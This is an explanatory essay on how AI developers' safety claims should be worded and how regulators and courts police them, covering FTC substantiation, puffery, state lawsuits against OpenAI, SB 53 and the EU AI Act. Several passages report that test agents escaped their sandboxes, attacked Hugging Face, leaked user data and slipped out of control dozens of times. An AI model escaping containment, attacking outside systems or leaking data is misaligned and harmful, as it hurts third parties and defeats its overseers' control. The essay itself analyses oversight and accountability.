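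Updating the assistant doesn't require repeating all the testing. The health service could test a new version on its 20,000 recorded calls within days, run a short silent trial and repeat only the parts of the pilot that depend on the model. It could also keep updating the assistant as often as it liked and make weaker claims. For example, if it replaced the model every two months, it could report only what each version did in its two months of use.

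This gives the service a reason to delay fixing a dangerous fault, because the update may also invalidate the evidence behind a valuable claim. The service could reduce that incentive by allowing urgent repairs immediately and marking the old claim as under review. But the repair is also unproved, and Srivastava treats every fix as a new claim that needs its own evidence.

General-purpose models raise a different problem, because they have no single use that anyone could pilot. Limiting each claim to one use helps when the developer names a use, but it helps less with a claim such as "our most aligned model yet", which covers every conversation anyone might have with the model. Mukundan and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a test represents future conversations, because those depend on users' choices, the model's replies and the product's design. Unless a developer can justify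 that assumption, it can report an average score only as a score on that test, not as a guarantee of how the model will behave.

A ladder of realism also works poorly for claims about dangerous abilities, because nobody should run a pilot to test whether customers can build a weapon. The tiers of Vishwarupe and colleagues are more useful for these claims because they depend on whether experts can inspect the evidence. They could apply to a laboratory test of a general-purpose model even if no later stage follows.

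Finally, ladders could encourage box-ticking. A company that wants to reach level 4 could run a field trial with ten friendly customers, collect no complaints and advertise that it had reached the level. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends surprise audits, test cases that change and independent evaluators, and it warns against treating a vendor's own tests as an audit. Mukundan and colleagues state that a completed template gives no assurance by itself. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

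This sort of gaming is more likely when a company publishes the level instead of the permitted sentence. "Level 4" looks the same whether ten customers used the product or ten thousand did. "Ten customers used version 2.3 for a week and reported no problems" is hard to mistake for strong evidence, although a company could still leave out customers who had stopped using the product.

### What testing the rules would involve

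Nobody has shown that any of these rules makes safety claims more accurate or protects the people who rely on them. Srivastava lists seven untested hypotheses about R-BED, including that different reviewers would assign the same status to a claim and that the rules would block unsupported decisions without blocking many good ones. Mukundan and colleagues likewise call for studies of whether assessors reach consistent findings and whether decisions improve. Zhao and colleagues' evidence grades have had the most use, on 22 real systems, but this shows only that the researchers could apply their own scheme.

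Researchers could study some of the basic questions inexpensively. They could give several reviewers the same test reports, ask each to write the strongest sentence the rules permit, and compare how much the sentences differ. They could also show hospital buyers either "safe for patients" or one of the paired claims from the triage table, and ask what the evidence had covered. If buyers who read a paired claim still believed that a silent trial had shown the assistant working without nurses, more careful wording would not be enough.

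## How regulators and courts police safety claims

The rules researchers have proposed for wording safety claims have no legal force, but a company that overstates its evidence may already be breaking the law. In the US, advertisers must have adequate evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement called the duty of substantiation.

### The duty to have evidence first

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 1972, the FTC decided that a company also breaks the law if it makes a factual claim without a reasonable basis. The case concerned a Pfizer lotion that supposedly numbed the nerves in sunburnt skin. The FTC dismissed its complaint against Pfizer but kept the principle.

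The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies that the advertiser has evidence for it, so a company can break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. For example, a developer might guess that its assistant misses fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies and advertise that figure. Even if a study later confirms the figure, the developer had no basis for the claim when it made it.

The amount of evidence required depends partly on the wording. An advertiser who cites a particular kind of support, as in "clinically tested", must have at least that. Otherwise, the FTC weighs six factors:

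- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the harm if the claim is false
- the benefit to buyers if it is true
- the cost of gathering evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For claims about health or safety, the FTC generally expects tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively, using accepted methods.

None of these factors is the stage of the evidence, but experts may expect evidence from a particular stage. Suppose a company advertises that its AI "prescribes safely without a doctor". If most experts would want results from unsupervised use, a pilot in which doctors approved every prescription is not enough. A narrower claim, such as "doctors approved 97 of our AI's first 100 prescriptions", states the evidence itself, so the company mainly needs accurate records of those 100 cases. The law doesn't require the narrower wording,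 but makes it much easier to defend.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, as it did against Workado and IntelliVision, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each later violation. State laws often allow penalties for a first violation. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual misleading communications as violations, and the penalties totaled about $302 million.

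In California, customers who sue over an advertising claim must prove that it is false or misleading, whereas the attorney general and some other officials can order the company to produce its evidence.

### Where puffery ends

The duty of substantiation covers factual claims but not puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers don't take as fact. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's challenge to Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading factual claim once Papa John's used it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim would influence buyers.

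By the same reasoning, a court might treat "the world's most aligned model" as puffery on a billboard, since people don't agree on how to measure alignment. If the same words appeared above a chart of rival models' test scores, they would look like a summary of the chart, and the developer would need evidence that the tests support them.

Having to prove specific claims gives companies a reason to be vague. A company needs proof to say its model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" but probably doesn't to say the model was "built with safety at its heart," even though the first claim is more useful to a buyer.

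### "Sandboxed", "monitored" and "safe for teens"

Some common safety terms can be either puffery or factual claims. One is "sandbox", a closed environment in which a developer runs software so that it can't affect anything outside. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, points out in the commentary *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that telling a business customer that agents run in contained environments might be advertising, while telling a model it has no internet access is not.

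| Claim | What a buyer could take it to mean | Evidence that would help support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sandboxed" | The agents can't reach outside systems | Attempts to break out, and independent checks of network traffic | The settings that engineers meant to use |
| "Monitored" | Somebody would notice misconduct in time to stop it | Planted misconduct, with the share caught and the time taken | Logs that nobody reads until after an incident |
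| "Safe for teens" | Serious harm is rare when teenagers use the product as they normally do | Tests designed around teenagers, working age checks, and follow-up of young users | Tests on adults, or an app store's age rating |

The claim that a chatbot is "safe for teens" should need the most evidence under the FTC's factors, because a false claim could contribute to a child's death. But nobody can ethically expose suicidal teenagers to an untested chatbot, so experts would probably accept simulated conversations first and closely monitored use later.

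A company could also argue that claims about its internal tests don't matter to people who use its chatbot to plan a holiday. That argument is weaker if the tests involve customers' data. According to Brinsa, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that agents had leaked data from its internal systems onto other companies' websites. The leaked data included 53 pictures that people had uploaded to ChatGPT.

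### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating several AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Brinsa reports that, according to officials, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said each demand is more than 50 pages long. The source also said that the FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing materials, and that it plans to make senior executives testify.

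The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare each claim with what the company knew on the day it made the claim. The FTC also plans to request information from METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. So far the FTC has only announced an investigation, which doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong.

### The state suits against OpenAI

At least 11 states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Their complaints contain allegations that no trial has tested.

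Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products.

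In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan summarises the five counts in Arizona's suit as a guide to the other suits. The last column below contains an assessment of whether more careful wording would have avoided each allegation.

| Type of count | What Arizona alleges | Would careful wording have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings | Largely |
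| Deception by omission | OpenAI hid its use of flattery and humanlike behaviour to make users dependent | Only if it had disclosed them |
| Unfairness | OpenAI designed a dangerous, addictive product without adequate testing or age checks | No |
| Unfairness | ChatGPT gives unlicensed, unverified and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | No |
| Deception | OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers | Partly, but it would also have had to disclose the incidents |

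Under federal law, which Arizona's courts may use as a guide, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company could therefore describe its evidence accurately and still lose on the two unfairness counts.

The first count also shows that a safety claim can be as short as an age rating. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states object to OpenAI's rating its app as suitable for ages "12+" and "13+". A parent may see that rating without reading any of the system card.

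The states suing OpenAI want courts to order oversight of its models, as well as corrections to its advertising. Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that harmed an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). It also wants the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until independent monitors have checked the company's safeguards. Texas sued on 23 October and asked for a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). If a court agreed, a case about false claims would subject OpenAI, but not its rivals, to something close to drug approval.

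OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). "Industry-leading" may be puffery, but anyone can check whether many rivals lack the same protections. OpenAI told Texas that it supports policies that apply to the whole AI industry, not just one company.

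### California's complaint

California's suit of 16 November is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

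California says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap could support a claim of deception by omission, depending on what OpenAI had said about the number of incidents and which ones a reasonable customer would want to know about.

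Outside investigators have already established much of what the agents did in July. The investigators did not decide whether OpenAI had a reasonable basis for its assurances when it gave them, and the court may have to decide that.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said about its tests. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the competition law, along with refunds, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to end the practices.

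OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That might help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than other labs', but it wouldn't make a misleading assurance accurate.

Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that somebody had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only the first might think no company's customers were affected.

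### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

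SB 53 forbids false statements but doesn't require a claim's wording to match the stage of its evidence. It is more lenient than the duty of substantiation in one respect, because it exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who sincerely wrote "our model poses no catastrophic risk" after a week of testing would still have to show that relying on so little testing was reasonable.

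The law requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Readers can compare a safety claim with this summary, and a customer who sees that outsiders had no role can discount the claim accordingly.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to linking a claim with its evidence. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that state the level of accuracy it tested and validated, how it measured that accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the result. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

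The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a telephone triage assistant would probably need such a declaration. The provider could not publish "98% accurate" in the instructions without the conditions behind the figure. But the Act doesn't prescribe different words for results from tests with actors, silent trials and real callers. A provider could accurately state that it validated the assistant on recorded calls, and a hurried buyer might still expect 98% accuracy on future calls.

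These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Separate duties have applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include the most capable models. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, attack the models' safeguards and document the results. The duties don't control how a developer describes this evidence in a launch announcement.

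Ordinary consumer law partly fills the gap. Under a 2005 EU directive, courts or authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. This power resembles the American duty of substantiation, except that the trader has to produce the evidence only after a challenge.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

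- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act is the most like drug law, but the FDA reviews a drug's label as well as the drug. A regulator that only decided whether a model could go on sale would leave the company free to describe it as it chose, subject to the usual ban on deception. Approval could itself lead to claim inflation if, for example, a company advertised a "government-approved" model to parents when the government had tested only whether it could help build weapons. Utah anticipated this problem when it barred Nolla Health from implying that the state endorsed its AI.

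### Free speech

US courts protect advertising, but less than political speech. The government may ban misleading advertisements. It may restrict truthful ones only if the restriction directly serves a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. A law that banned the word "safe" until a product reached general use could fail this test, because it would ban some true statements.

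In 2015, a federal appeals court applied the test to evidence requirements in a case about POM Wonderful, which had advertised that its pomegranate juice could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and impotence. The court upheld the FTC's finding that many of the advertisements were deceptive, and let the FTC require a randomised trial before the company made similar claims about disease. It rejected a blanket requirement for two trials, because one good trial might be enough to support a claim that consumers would benefit from hearing.

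The government can demand a particular kind of study if it justifies the demand for the specific claim. A rule that required every AI product to complete the same series of studies would be easier to challenge than one that allowed narrower claims on weaker evidence.

The closest American precedent for matching phrases to the strength of evidence is probably in food law. In 1999, an appeals court ruled that the FDA could not reject health claims for dietary supplements without considering whether a disclaimer would stop them from misleading people. The FDA responded in 2003 with standard wording for different grades of evidence, including a phrase for evidence that is "limited and not conclusive". But in FDA research published in 2005, consumers had trouble distinguishing the grades by wording alone. Anyone who drafts similar phrases for AI should test them on readers first.

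Laws that require companies to publish information raise a different free-speech problem. In 2024, an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. An AI developer might object to SB 53's reports on similar grounds. The state could reply that a test result is a fact, whereas the definition of hate speech is a matter of opinion, but an assessment of catastrophic risk contains both fact and opinion.

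### Government as judge of truth

In July 2026, the FTC published a draft policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems". The agency was concerned that companies might be manipulating their systems' answers in ways consumers wouldn't expect, including for undisclosed ideological reasons.

Critics from different political traditions objected. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned of "algorithmic speech policing" in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

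These objections apply more strongly to policing a model's answers than to policing its maker's advertisements. Officials may have to take a side in a political argument to decide whether a chatbot's account of an election is accurate, but they need only the test records to decide whether a company had tested its age checks before calling them reliable. The critics also accept some enforcement. The R Street Institute says states should enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm, and Noble and Tsukayama want the FTC to concentrate on protecting consumers.

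The two kinds of policing overlap when the advertised quality is in dispute. If a developer claims that its model is "politically neutral", officials can't check the claim without some standard of neutrality. They could ask the developer to publish its own standard and then check whether the model meets it, but readers would have to judge whether the standard is any good.

### The risk of silence

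Companies might also respond to lawsuits by disclosing less. The October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, so its lawyers may wonder whether it should have published them. Requests for an evaluator's files could make companies reluctant to give evaluators access. The worst response would be to stop looking for problems, because companies can't disclose incidents they haven't found. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching its records.

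Saying nothing also carries legal risk, because leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, as California and Arizona allege against OpenAI. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. A company could avoid triggering that deadline by not looking for incidents, so the EU's duty to evaluate the most capable models is a useful complement.

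Safe harbours, which protect certain statements from liability, can make candour less risky. Examples include SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and drug law's protection for scientific exchange. Courts have also created a narrow safe harbour. In 2013, an appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a competitor's false-advertising suit over a journal article that compared drugs for premature babies' lungs. The court held that a company isn't liable for conclusions drawn from genuine data on a disputed scientific question if the article describes the data and methods accurately. The company could also quote the article in its marketing if it didn't misrepresent the conclusions.

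A system card might not qualify, because it usually has no outside peer review and helps to sell the product. Legislators could write a safe harbour for test results that a developer reports in a system card with the model version, the method, the failures and the names of any outside reviewers. The protection should end when the developer turns the result into a broader claim. For example, it would cover "The model never left the permitted target in this test" in the system card and in an advertisement that quoted it accurately, but the developer would need separate evidence to say "You can trust it with your network".
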